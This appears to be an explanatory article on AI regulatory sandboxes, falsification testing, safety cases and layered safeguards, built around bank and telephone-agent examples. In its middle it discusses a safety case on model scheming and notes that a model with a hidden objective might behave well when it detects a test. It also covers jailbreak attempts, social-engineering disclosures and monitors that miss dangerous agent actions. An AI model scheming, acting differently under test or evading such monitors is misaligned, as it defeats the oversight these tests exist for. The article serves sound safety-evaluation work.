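# Regulatory sandboxes and reproducible falsification testing of AI safety claims

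## Regulatory sandboxes, safety claims and testing by attempted refutation

A regulator deciding whether the public may use an AI system often starts from the developer's own pre-release test results. Even honest results can be weak evidence, because the company chose the tests and wanted the system to pass. The tests may also differ from real use in ways that nobody noticed. *Balancing Innovation and Oversight*, a review of AI trials around the world by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, describes models that pass internal tests and then perform worse in real use, a problem that engineers call underspecification.

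A regulatory sandbox is a time-limited trial of a product under a regulator's supervision, on terms both sides agree in advance, sometimes with certain rules waived. It lets the regulator watch the product in use. One way to design the trial is falsification testing, which comes from the philosophy of science. The tester names beforehand the result that would show a safety claim to be false, then tries hard to get that result. Either practice can exist without the other, but the regulator may learn little about safety from a sandbox without falsification testing.

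### Origins in British finance

The idea for the regulatory sandbox came from clinical trials. In 2014 the British finance minister, George Osborne, asked the government's chief scientific adviser, Mark Walport, for advice on financial technology. Walport responded in March 2015 with the report *FinTech Futures*. Its eighth recommendation was that firms pilot new financial products with real customers, subject to ethical approval, an agreed protocol, a provisional licence and close oversight. According to a later government account, *Science advice driving innovation* (2025), Osborne took up the idea in that month's Budget and passed it to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises the conduct of British financial firms.

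The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox* (2015), published that November, proposed a "safe space" where firms could test products without immediately facing all the usual regulatory consequences. The scheme opened for applications in June 2016, so some histories date it to 2015 and others to 2016. But supervised trials under relaxed rules are older than the name. In 2004 the Philippine central bank let two telecoms companies pilot mobile money before any rules for it existed, and it published formal guidelines five years later.

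The FCA's options depended on the firm. It could give a start-up without a licence a restricted one, valid only for the test. Firms that already had a licence worried more about being punished later. For them, the FCA could waive a rule where EU law allowed, or give written guidance on how a rule applied. It could also promise in a letter to take no enforcement action over the test, as long as the firm kept to the agreed conditions. The letter bound only the FCA, which could still close the test, and the firm remained liable to its customers.

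Demand was high from the start. In the first round, 69 firms applied and the FCA accepted 24 (*Financial Conduct Authority unveils successful sandbox firms on the second anniversary*, 2016). Over the first two rounds, the FCA received 146 applications and accepted 50, and 41 firms had tested or were still testing when it published its *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017).

One of those trials came close to a falsification test. A property company promised to sell a customer's house within 90 days or else lend the customer 95% of its market value, interest-free. The FCA made the company hold extra capital in case it had to pay out, and the trial examined whether the company could sell in time. Any house still unsold on day 91 would have counted against the promise. The FCA's published account covers customer demand and pricing but gives no figure for sales within the 90 days.

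In one trial of automated financial advice, the customer received the computer's recommendation immediately, with a warning not to act on it until a second message confirmed that it was suitable. A qualified adviser checked the advice between the two messages. The delay protected the customer and gave the firm an adviser's judgment to compare with the algorithm's output.

The FCA judged its first year mostly by commercial measures. Three quarters of the firms in the first round completed their tests, around 90% of those were heading for a wider launch, and at least 40% had attracted investment. That was reasonable for a scheme whose stated purpose was competition. It does mean that a firm could finish its time in the sandbox successfully without anyone having made a serious attempt to show that its product was harmful. (The FCA did require safeguards in every test, but a safeguard limits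 the damage from a failure, which is a different job from finding one.)

Other countries copied the scheme, and then other sectors did. The OECD's *Regulatory Sandboxes in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) estimated that there were about one hundred sandboxes worldwide. A 2025 count cited by the Future of Privacy Forum found 31 national sandboxes focused on AI, and *Chapter VI* of the EU AI Act requires every member state to have at least one running by 2 August 2027. The term's meaning has broadened as sandboxes have spread. Some sandboxes waive rules, while the French data protection authority's offers advice without waiving any. The OECD acknowledges that no definition is universally accepted.

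### What a sandbox is not

Programmers used the word "sandbox" before regulators did, to mean an isolated place to run software, so that a fault or an attack cannot reach the rest of the machine or network. A regulatory sandbox is an agreement with a regulator and has little in common with this piece of engineering, for which "test environment" is a clearer name. The FCA blurred the distinction in 2015 by also proposing a "virtual sandbox", in which firms would try out products on public or shared data without entering the market.

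People also confuse regulatory sandboxes with conformity assessment, the formal check that a product meets legal requirements. Under the EU's definition, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, that check covers only the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. A sandbox trial can supply evidence for a conformity assessment, but the two have different purposes.

| Method | What it is | What it can show | What it cannot show |
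|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory sandbox | A supervised trial, often with real users | How the product and its users behave in practice | Harms too rare or too slow to appear in a short, small trial |
| Test environment | A closed technical set-up for running and watching a system | What the system does when a dangerous action seems open to it | How it behaves in conditions that the set-up lacks |
| Benchmark | A fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule | How several systems compare on the same tasks | Behaviour on any other task |
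| Simulator | An artificial copy of real surroundings, such as traffic | Responses to situations too dangerous to stage | Whether the copy resembles the real thing closely enough |
| Conformity assessment | A formal check against legal requirements | Whether the product meets the rules as written | Safety from harms that the rules leave out |

A regulator may well use all five on one product, but none of them establishes how to interpret a passing result. The most useful starting point for interpreting one is almost a century old.

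### One counterexample against any number of passes

Karl Popper (1902–1994), a philosopher of science born in Vienna, argued that scientific theories differ from other kinds of belief in that some possible observation would show them to be false. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, first published in German in 1934, he based this on the logical point that a single observation can contradict a general statement, but no number of observations can prove one.

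Suppose a bank claims that its AI assistant never sends money to an account the customer has not approved. A single conversation in which the assistant makes such a payment proves the claim false. If a tester tries 10,000 conversations and finds no such payment, the results still do not prove the claim, because the next conversation could produce one.

Safety claims suit testing by attempted refutation because most of them are claims that something will not happen. Popper saw laws of nature as prohibitions of this kind, and held that a law has more content the more it forbids. His example of a statement that forbids nothing is "It will rain or not rain here tomorrow". "The system is safe when people use it responsibly" can likewise forbid nothing if the developer can classify every harmful use as irresponsible.

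The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that Popper thought supporting evidence is easy to find for virtually any theory, and so should count only when it comes from a prediction that could have failed. This matters in practice because a developer with a product to sell can collect favourable results more or less indefinitely.

The asymmetry is reversed for claims that a danger exists. A single success proves the claim "There is some message that makes the assistant pay a stranger", and no number of failed attempts can disprove it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* uses the example of unicorns, where not seeing one here does not rule out one somewhere else. So a search for failures can show that a system is unsafe but, strictly speaking, can never show that it is safe.

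Popper saw that people can always evade a refutation by changing a definition afterwards or adding a convenient assumption. The bank, for example, could say that the customer had given approval by mentioning the stranger's account earlier in the conversation. Popper's remedy was to agree in advance which observations would refute the theory. A falsification test of a safety claim tries to produce the result that was agreed in advance to refute it. A counterexample is a single input or course of events in which the system violates the property its developer claimed.

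Some excuses for a failed prediction are legitimate. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's laws predicted, astronomers kept the laws and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it. They used this hypothesis to work out where to look, and in 1846 they found Neptune. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this as Popper's example of a legitimate rescue, since the hypothesis led to a new prediction that could itself have failed. The same standard works for the bank. If its engineers blame an outdated filter, they can install the current one and let the tester repeat the conversation and try some new ones.

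The counterexample may also be wrong. A faulty log could show a payment that never happened, or the tester could have been running last year's version. Popper accepted this, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that for him one contrary observation is enough to refute a theory in logic but never in practice. Somebody has to decide whether to accept the observation, and Popper compared that decision to a jury's verdict, which follows rules and evidence but can still be overturned by a later court. A regulator seems to be in a similar position.

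Popper's account of testing fits safety regulation less well in two ways. First, many safety claims concern rates. If the bank says that fewer than one conversation in 100,000 goes wrong, a single bad conversation does not refute the claim, so the tester has to count how many go wrong. Second, Popper denied that passing tests ever gives grounds for thinking a theory true, or even probable, so a regulator who took him literally could never approve anything.

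The philosopher Deborah Mayo offers a solution in her account of severe testing, in which a claim gains credibility by passing a test that would probably have exposed a flaw if there were one. Five hundred attempts by skilled fraudsters to trick the bank's assistant might be a severe test, but ten thousand polite questions about account balances are not, because a badly flawed assistant would pass those too. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) applies Mayo's idea to software that makes predictions about people. It treats "this algorithm predicts what it is supposed to predict" as a hypothesis to try to refute, using a test that an algorithm will very probably fail if the hypothesis is false. For regulators this looks like a better guide than Popper's stricter view, although they can still disagree about how likely a test must be to expose a flaw.

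### Claims, architectures and safety cases

A safety claim states that a named system, used in a named way, keeps a named harm below a stated level. The bank's claim is that version 4 of the assistant, when personal customers use it in the phone app, pays an unapproved account in fewer than one conversation in 100,000. A claim that this never happens sets the level at zero.

The safety architecture is everything meant to keep the system safe. At the bank, it might consist of the AI model, a filter on incoming messages, a list of accounts the assistant may pay, a monitor that flags odd payments, and an employee who reviews the flags. If a fraudster gets the model to attempt a payment and the list blocks it, the model has failed but the architecture has not, so the claim still stands. If the bank later removes the list to save customers trouble, its old test results no longer support the claim.

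A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The bank's safety case might argue that the assistant can pay only listed accounts, that only the customer can change the list, and that 500 attempts to get round these controls all failed. A defeater is a specific reason to doubt the argument. For example, all 500 attempts may have been in English, while a third of the customers write in Polish. Safety cases came into formal use in the British nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and have since spread to cars, healthcare, high-rise buildings and AI. Engineers in these industries update the case from the start of development until the system is retired.

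*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes between claims in a safety case that assert safety directly, claims that hold only under specific constraints, and claims that rest on the system's capabilities. "The assistant does not pay strangers" is a direct assertion. "It does not pay strangers while the list is switched on" adds a constraint, and "it has no means of making payments" is about capability. A tester would try to refute each kind of claim differently.

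Safety cases are in some tension with falsification, because whoever writes a safety case is arguing for a conclusion and will naturally gather support for it. The two are compatible if the regulator reads the case as a list of claims to try to refute.

### Getting the same result again

Popper required that other people be able to check any observation that science relies on. There are three grades of checking for test results, and their names are easy to mix up.

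Repeatability means that the same team gets the same result again with the same set-up. For example, the bank's testers run their 500 attacks a second time and again find no bad payment. With AI systems, "the same result" usually has to mean a similar failure rate, because many models vary in their answers to the same question.

Reproducibility means that a different team gets the same result with the original team's materials. The regulator's contractor runs the bank's 500 attacks and scoring program on its own computers. If the results match, the bank's result is less likely to have come from a mistake or an unrecorded setting, but the attacks themselves could still be poor.

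Replication means that a different team gets the same result using its own materials. A university group that has never seen the bank's attacks writes new ones, in both Polish and English, and scores the outcomes by its own method. Replication is the most expensive of the three and the only one that could reveal that the original attacks were too easy.

### The order of the work

The developer first states the claim and the observation that would refute it. Engineers then make the system testable, which at the bank means letting testers examine the filter and the payment list separately as well as together. Next, the developer and the regulator agree on the legal setting: who may take part, which rules the regulator relaxes, and what stops the trial. These steps must come before anyone looks for failures, because once someone finds one, both sides have an interest in arguing about whether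 it counts.

Testers then search for failures and record both the number of failures and the number of attempts. Another team repeats the test, and the regulator decides whether to allow, restrict or refuse the use. If a refutation is confirmed, the developer starts again with a repaired system or a more modest claim, and tests that the old version passed do not automatically count for the new one.

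## Stating a safety claim so that a test can refute it

Suppose a telephone company runs a customer-service agent, an AI system that chats with users and can look up accounts. The company says that the agent protects customer data. A tester then persuades the agent to give out a stranger's address. The company might reply that an address is not very sensitive, that no real customer would behave as the tester did, that engineers have since updated the agent, or that the agent still protects data well if it fails only once in so many conversations. Any of these replies could be true. The company's claim is too vague to rule them out, so no test result would require the company to withdraw it.

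Researchers write sentences like this too. *Considering ethical issues in evaluation studies on remote patient monitoring*, a review of studies on patients with cancer or heart disease, found that 82.6% of the studies gave little or no information on how the technology protected data, and some simply called a tool "secure".

A better version of the company's claim is: "When a user asks for another customer's record, version 3.1 discloses it in at most 1 in 10,000 such conversations." This specifies the system, the situation, the property and the limit. The company still has to add a confidence level, a refuting observation (the result that would make it give up the claim) and a consequence.

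### The parts of a testable claim

| Part | In the example | What the company could say without it |
|---|---|---|
| System version | Version 3.1: the model, its instructions, its filters and its access to the account database | "That was the old version." |
| Conditions of use | Chats on the company's website from January to June in which a user asks for another customer's record | "Nobody uses it like that." |
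| Property | The agent states or confirms any detail in the record | "An address isn't really customer data." |
| Numerical limit | At most 1 such conversation in 10,000 | "It's still very rare." |
| Confidence level | 95% | "We tried 50 conversations and found nothing." |
| Refuting observation | Four or more disclosures in 10,000 test conversations | "Those results are within the normal range." |
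| Consequence | The company switches off account look-up until a new version passes | "We take this finding seriously." |

The company has to decide what counts as a new version. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) lists several assumptions behind ordinary testing, including that old evidence stays valid until someone declares a change to the system. An agent that keeps notes from earlier conversations could change without anyone declaring it, so the company should specify in its description of version 3.1 whether the agent keeps such notes.

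The words "such conversation" restrict the limit to conversations that include a request for somebody else's record. Without that restriction, if only one conversation in 20,000 included such a request, an agent that granted every such request would still meet a limit of 1 disclosure in 10,000 conversations. The rate also depends on who is asking. The agent might refuse almost everyone who asks outright but give in to one in fifty of those who pose as the customer's husband. So the company has to say where the test conversations come from, for example half from last year's real requests and half from scripts by fraud investigators.

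Published safety claims often omit the information needed to test them. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), a proposal to a large AI conference, gives the example of a claim that a model refuses 99% of "jailbreak variants", which are messages written to get round its rules. Developers typically withhold the messages and leave out the scoring rules, so an outsider cannot tell what the model was tested on or what counted as a refusal.

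A limit also needs a reason. If the company receives 50,000 requests for other people's records each year, a limit of 1 in 10,000 allows about five disclosures a year. A regulator may think five is too many, but can now dispute a definite number of disclosures.

The claim includes dates because users learn new tricks, and without an end date the company could cite January's test for years. Warnings need dates as well. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, points out that nobody can refute a prediction that something will happen unless it includes a deadline. One example is the warning that someone will guess a six-character password. Herley had used one at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but that does not refute the warning, because someone could still guess the password tomorrow.

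The limit and the confidence level are both probabilities and are easy to confuse. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) compares a safety claim to a weather forecast. If a forecaster predicts sun, and past forecasts of sun have been right 19 times out of 20, the 95% describes the forecasting rather than the weather. In the telephone company's claim, the limit of 1 in 10,000 describes the agent, and the 95% describes the test. An agent over the limit should have at most a 5% chance of passing, and an agent within the limit should have at most a 5% chance of having the claim refuted. A developer can trade one number against the other, since a more modest claim about the system may warrant more confidence.

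That 95% accounts only for chance in sampling the test conversations. The test conversations may also differ from real ones, and that uncertainty is much harder to quantify. Barrett, Fox and colleagues tried to do so for a small piece of a safety case with seven components, and found that 95% confidence in the whole required about 99.3% in each. They also cite interviews with 19 safety practitioners, 13 of whom viewed such calculations negatively and one positively. It seems wiser to use the number only for sampling uncertainty and to describe the other uncertainties in words.

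Because the claim allows a few disclosures, a test must count them to refute it. Four or more in 10,000 test conversations would be enough, since an agent exactly at the limit would produce that many only about 2% of the time. Three or fewer would not establish the claim, because an agent with twice the permitted rate would also stay within that range about 86% of the time. Telling the two agents apart takes a longer test. The company and the regulator should therefore agree on what happens if the result is inconclusive, such as limiting the agent to a small group of trial customers.

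A refutable safety claim can be stated briefly. *Measuring a scaffold from inside*, an article about one AI platform, makes eight predictions and gives for each the evidence so far, the records a reviewer could check and the condition that would count against it. The article acknowledges that the platform's operator wrote the tests, so someone else still needs to test the predictions.

*How a Prediction Dies* (2026) describes a case from a platform for registering and challenging claims. An author tried to mark a claim as refuted, but the server rejected the entry because its list of statuses did not include that option. The author had to post the refutation as an ordinary message and mark the claim as "not submitted". A regulator could make the same mistake with a form that offers only "passed" and "further work needed".

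### A published claim with an undefined term

In a safety case published in 2025, Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. The company reasoned that a model would need two things to cause such harm: the stealth of the most skilled humans and "basic situational awareness", roughly a working knowledge of what it is and how people oversee it. The company's tests suggested that Gemini did not have both.

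*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Stephen Barrett, Robin Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) found that the safety case never defined "severe harm". Before they could continue, the reviewers had to define it themselves as losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident. The case covered "internal deployment", but it was unclear whether that meant within DeepMind or the whole of Google, which has about 185,000 employees, and whether "AI model" included the tools and memory that would come with the model in practice.

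Barrett and Bloomfield returned to the case with other colleagues in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026). They objected that "basic situational awareness" was too imprecise for anyone to say what would satisfy or defeat the claim. The vagueness also left room to design the test tasks, or interpret the results, to favour the conclusion the developer wanted. For instance, if a model guessed from a file name that it was in a test, readers could disagree about whether that was basic awareness or luck.

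The reviewers found the company's case unusually explicit and praised the company for publishing the tests. They could not tell whether the company had relied on the case when deciding to deploy the model or had meant it only as research.

The second paper also tries to write a better claim, for an invented robotics company that wants a Gemini coding agent to write software for its robots. The claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. Unacceptable harm means a loss above $10 million, any death or more than one casualty. If the company changes the model, the surrounding software or the agent's permissions, the agent may only propose code until it passes the tests again.

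This claim is far more definite, but it still has problems. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues note that nobody derived the figure of 1 in 10,000 or assessed how much confidence it deserves. They also count harm over the robots' whole working life, so evidence refuting the claim could appear years after the three months end. A regulator would have to rely on narrower claims that a test can check sooner, such as one about the share of planted harmful code that the company's checks catch.

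### Blaming something other than the claim

Even when a claim is precise, the meaning of a failed test can be unclear. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued early in the twentieth century that nobody can test a hypothesis by itself. A prediction depends on both the hypothesis and other assumptions, such as those about the instruments, so a failed prediction shows that at least one of these is wrong but not which one. The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended the argument from physics to all knowledge, and it is now called the Duhem–Quine problem.

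*Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes Duhem's example of an experiment on whether light is a stream of particles. The particle theory implied that light travels faster in water than in air, but Léon Foucault found the reverse. Many physicists took this as a refutation of the theory. Duhem thought they could have kept the claim that light consists of particles and changed some other assumption, if they had thought it worth the effort.

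Changing another assumption is sometimes the right response to a failed prediction. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers proposed an unseen planet, and Neptune was found. When Mercury also strayed, they proposed another, Vulcan. Both proposals looked equally sensible at the time, but Vulcan did not exist, and Mercury's orbit had no satisfactory explanation until Einstein's general theory of relativity.

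*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists seven explanations for a failed prediction, and all of them could apply to the telephone company. If the test produces disclosures:

- the agent may really leak records;
- the "stranger" may have authorised the user to see the account;
- somebody may have set up the test incorrectly;
- the logging software may have failed;
- the test users may have been unlike real ones;
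- the grader, the person or program that scores the conversations, may have made a mistake;
- the disclosures may be the few that the claim allows.

The remedy is to write down these assumptions before the test, with a way of checking each one. Three call-centre employees could read the test conversations and remove any that seem unrealistic; after that, neither side may dispute their realism. The tester could record the version and settings on the day of the test. To check the grader, both sides could mix in 100 conversations whose correct scores they already know, half of them containing disclosures, and require the grader to score at least 98 correctly. This resembles a positive control, a check that a procedure gives the expected response when there should be one. It also guards against the opposite error, in which the agent passes only because the grader misses disclosures.

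No list of objections will be complete, because, as Quine held, people can keep any belief "come what may" if they change enough of their others. A written agreement can't prevent this, but it can make it more expensive. If the company thinks of a new objection after a bad result, it can correct the supposed fault and pay for a repeat test, but the claim counts as refuted until then. This rule will sometimes be unfair to a company with a sound objection, but the alternative is to let every company search for excuses after seeing the result.

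### Three kinds of defeater

Even a test that goes as planned can leave specific reasons for doubt, called defeaters. The three main kinds each call for a different response.

A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim itself is false. For example, complaint records might show nine disclosures among last month's 4,000 requests for other people's data, regardless of the test result. The reviewers of the Gemini case raised a rebutting defeater against the premise that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. They cite a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that involved no concealment but crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024, at an estimated cost of at least $2 billion in Britain alone. They also cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost more than $460 million after a bad software release in 2012, although that loss is below their billion-dollar threshold.

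An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence for a claim. The telephone company's grader might check only for full addresses and so miss every conversation in which the agent gave out just a postcode. In the Gemini case, the human scores used for comparison were noisy, and on two of five tasks the comparison gave the opposite result. The claim may still be true, but someone has to repeat the measurement before it can count as support for the claim.

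An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, even if the evidence itself is correct. The grader may have scored every conversation correctly, but if all the test users asked for the record in their first message, the results are weak evidence about fraudsters who chat for twenty minutes first. The company can either run new tests or narrow the claim to users who ask immediately. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues raise a similar doubt about Gemini, which might be stealthier with tools, memory and accumulated context than it was in the tests. These defeaters are easy to miss because nothing is wrong with the data. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) warns that organisations can collect figures consistently and report them accurately, yet still use them to back a claim the figures cannot support.

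Goodenough (2015), in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, describes confidence as the absence of doubt, and as growing when people identify and eliminate reasons for doubt. This view suits testing by attempted refutation, but people cannot eliminate a doubt that has not occurred to them. That is a good reason to have outsiders look for doubts too.

### Present, rare or absent

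One success proves that a model has a capability, but a failure is weaker evidence that it lacks one, because something incidental may have caused the failure. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) gives the example of asking a language model to judge whether sentences are grammatical. A model that tracks grammar well may still do badly, because stating a judgment about grammar is a separate skill. A tester who looks for a dangerous capability in the wrong way could miss it for the same reason.

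Of the three kinds of claim, only the claim that a rate stays below a limit is one that tests can both refute and, with enough attempts, support. A developer who cannot justify a limit can instead compare versions and claim, for example, that version 3.1 discloses no more often than version 3.0. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* calls this a marginal safety claim. Tests can refute it, but it offers little reassurance if version 3.0 disclosed often.

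No number of clean conversations can prove that something never happens, such as "the agent never discloses another customer's record". The company could instead change the design so that the agent can open only the logged-in user's account. An engineer could then inspect the permissions, which would provide much stronger evidence than a series of refusals.

For an AI model's general abilities there may be no such permission to inspect, and developers replace the broad claim with a narrower one. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) starts with the claim that a system cannot make cyberattackers more capable and narrows it to the claim that the system scored no higher than a cybersecurity apprentice on a named set of tasks. A test can refute the narrow claim, but inferring the broad claim from it is open to undercutting defeaters. The reviewers of the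 Gemini case judged that its tests gave moderate support to claims about the tasks themselves and only weak support to claims about what the model could do in real use. The problem is worse for a claim that a model has no hidden objective, since a model that had one might behave well whenever it detected signs of a test.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues expect that developers of the most capable models will soon be unable to argue that their systems lack dangerous abilities. The developers would then have to argue that safeguards keep harm rare, a claim that counting cases of harm can at least address.

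Herley identifies a related problem with claims that a safeguard is necessary. Refuting such a claim would require finding a system that is secure without the safeguard, but nobody can observe that a system is secure. Security advice therefore accumulates, because a new attack can justify adding a measure but no observation can justify removing one. A numerical limit partly solves this problem, because the telephone company could switch off one filter in a test and see whether the agent still stays below 1 disclosure in 10,000.

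### Risks without precedent

Some of the most important safety questions concern events that have never happened, and a regulator who considered only refutable claims would have to ignore much of what experts say about them. Goemans and colleagues state their overall threshold in words, as "no unacceptable cyber risk", because they thought nobody could yet evaluate numerical risk thresholds for frontier AI reliably, and that a number would suggest more rigour than the methods could provide. They accept that their wording leaves a lot to interpretation. They also think it may be impossible to foresee entirely new kinds of AI-assisted attack, let alone test for them in advance.

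This is a good objection to demanding a number for everything. But it is often possible to narrow a claim about an unprecedented event until a test can reach part of it. Barrett, Fox and colleagues do this, with invented figures, for the claim that an AI system poses no risk from novel cyberattacks. They argue that the developer would detect a new kind of attack and take the system offline within seven days, and that such an attack would not cause more than $1 billion of damage in that time. A drill that took nine days would refute the first part. (A successful drill would still leave a doubt that they record themselves, which is that staff may not follow the procedure under the pressure of a real attack.)

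The second part relies on the observation that no past attack of a new kind had done so much damage that quickly, and it assumes that AI-assisted attacks will be similar. That assumption is a judgment that no drill can test, and much of the argument depends on it.

Narrowing a claim always leaves something out. As Herley notes, a system can meet every security goal its designers set and still fail because an attacker does something they had not considered. The developer should label whatever is left over as a judgment, and say who made it, why, what would change that person's mind and when they will review it. For instance, the telephone company's head of fraud might believe that nobody will invent a new way of impersonating customers before June. The regulator can give that opinion some weight and ask for extra monitoring in case it is wrong, but should not record it as a test result.

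## Making each part of a safety architecture testable

The telephone company's claim covers the whole customer-service agent. If testers find four disclosures in 10,000 conversations, the claim fails, but the company does not learn which part let the requests through. A pass is hard to interpret too. One safeguard may have prevented every disclosure while another did nothing, and the company might later remove the one that worked, believing the other was enough.

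Suppose the agent has two safeguards. A request filter reads each message and blocks requests for another person's record. A permission check then compares the account the agent is trying to open with the accounts this user may see. To find out what each safeguard contributes, testers have to be able to separate the agent's components, and the company has to build the agent to allow this.

### What testers need from the design

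Each layer needs its own claim, such as "the filter blocks at least 99% of requests for another customer's record". Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* proposes storing such claims in a form software can read. Each entry gives the property, a plain description, the metric, the measured value, the test conditions and the evidence. The evidence includes a hash, a short code computed from the tested file that changes whenever the file changes, so a result for one version of the filter can't be mistaken for a result for the next.

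The claim also needs a definition of what counts as stopping a request, because many safeguards can refer a case to a human. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested AI models as judges of actions that an AI agent might propose, such as deleting a company's database. One judge missed 1.4% of the dangerous actions if referrals counted as caught and 9.8% if they did not. The 9.8% figure is the right one to use if nobody reads the referrals.

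Testers then need to run each layer alone. The filter should have a mode that records its decisions without enforcing them, so that every request reaches the permission check. Testers may also have to take the AI model out of the test, since a well-behaved model might rarely try to open a forbidden account, leaving the permission check mostly untested. Yang assumed that the agent was already compromised and gave the proposed actions directly to the safeguards. The telephone company could do the same with a script that requests forbidden accounts.

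None of this is possible if the company merges its safeguards into one component. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues that without explicit boundaries, nobody can separately estimate how often each layer fails, or how often one fails when another already has.

Logs and frozen versions matter because a provider can run a different version of a model from the one requested. In Yang's study, this happened to one judge in 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those batches, the version name logged with each call was the only sign of the change. The substitutions affected 79% of the dangerous actions in one test collection and 32% in another, so comparing the collections would partly have meant comparing two versions of the judge.

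The last requirement is a list of the assumptions that connect the layers. At the telephone company, these might be that the log-in system has identified the user correctly, the list of authorised users is up to date, and the agent can reach the database only through the permission check.

*The Testability Gap* (2026) surveyed 59 systems that advertise a "cognitive architecture", an arrangement of named mechanisms around a language model. About 22% gave no reference to the code behind those mechanisms, and another 42% included some dead references. Most of the dead references seem to have been wrong when they were written. Only one system came with criteria for its own falsification.

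### Breaking a layer on purpose

Fault injection means deliberately causing a fault to see whether the rest of the system contains it. It is an old engineering technique, and the car industry's safety standard, ISO 26262, recommends it during system integration, according to *LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection* (2025).

The simplest fault to test at the telephone company is a filter that approves everything. The permission check should still keep disclosures within the rate its own claim allows. A second test could make the permission check crash or take a minute to answer. The agent should then refuse the request.

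*AgentCheck* (2026) describes a program that sits between an agent and its tools and alters the tools' responses. It can introduce twelve types of fault, grouped into three families. Five agent set-ups passed 92% of the tests in which a tool failed to run properly and 92% of the security tests, but only 48% of the tests with faulty data. Perhaps agents notice error messages more easily than plausible wrong answers. If so, the telephone company should worry more about an outdated list of authorised users than about a crash.

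Language models' behaviour varies from run to run, so a fault-injection test needs fault-free runs for comparison, to distinguish damage from ordinary variation. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) describes 6,814 runs on 218 tasks. In each faulty run, the experimenters flipped two bits in one of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and changed nothing else. Each task had 15 to 25 faulty runs and 8 to 13 fault-free ones.

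Deciding which faults to inject is harder. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent's failures often come from deviations in its reasoning, where there is no broken part or explicit logic error to imitate. Testers can still inject the result of such a deviation, such as a request to open the wrong account, without reproducing its cause.

A model's tendency to refuse is also a layer of the safety architecture, and testers may be able to switch it off. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) proposes a pilot in which the developer identifies the internal components responsible for refusals. An outside verifier then disables them inside a sealed computing environment and checks that refusals drop. If refusals don't drop, the developer's explanation of why the model refuses is wrong, even if the intact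 model has an excellent refusal rate. According to the paper, the test will probably need refinement because models spread their computations over many components.

### When both layers miss the same request

Suppose the filter and the permission check each miss 1% of forbidden requests. If the misses are independent, both layers miss 1% of 1%, or 1 request in 10,000, which just meets the company's claim.

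Now suppose that half of each layer's misses have a shared cause. For example, to avoid blocking carers and spouses, both layers might use the same list of authorised users, which might still include some former partners. Both layers would then miss the same 0.5% of requests. Each layer's remaining misses, also about 0.5%, would overlap only by chance, adding about 0.0025%. Together, the layers would miss about 0.5% of requests, about fifty times the claimed rate. At 50,000 forbidden requests a year, that is about 250 disclosures instead of five.

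| Share of each layer's misses with a common cause | Requests that both layers miss | Disclosures per 50,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 5 |
| 1% | 0.02% | 10 |
| 10% | 0.11% | 54 |
| 50% | 0.50% | 251 |
| All | 1% | 500 |

The second row is perhaps the most worrying, because a common cause behind one miss in a hundred is enough to double the disclosures. The general formula, which Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, apply to AI safeguards, gives the same warning. If two layers miss shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the same requests, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then both miss

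*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

When both shares are 1%, this equals 0.0001 + 0.0099ρ, so a correlation of about 0.01 doubles the result. Most tests could not distinguish a correlation that small from zero.

As a safety architecture gains layers, assuming that they fail independently becomes more tempting and more dangerous. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) give the example of ten protections that each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion, but if the failures always coincide, it is one in ten. Dung and Mai also compared seven AI safety techniques against seven general failure modes, and tentatively concluded that many of the techniques share failure modes. Their analysis is theoretical, so it can guide a search for common causes but doesn't estimate failure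 rates.

### Testing for independence

The company should therefore also name an observation that would refute its claim that the layers are independent. Testers could run the same 10,000 forbidden requests past each layer separately. The filter should miss about 100 of them. If the layers are independent, the permission check should miss about one of those 100, but if half the misses share a cause, it will miss about 50. As in the test of the whole agent, four or more requests missed by both layers would be a reasonable refuting observation. This threshold would almost certainly detect a fifty-fold increase in shared misses, but it would usually fail to detect a doubling.

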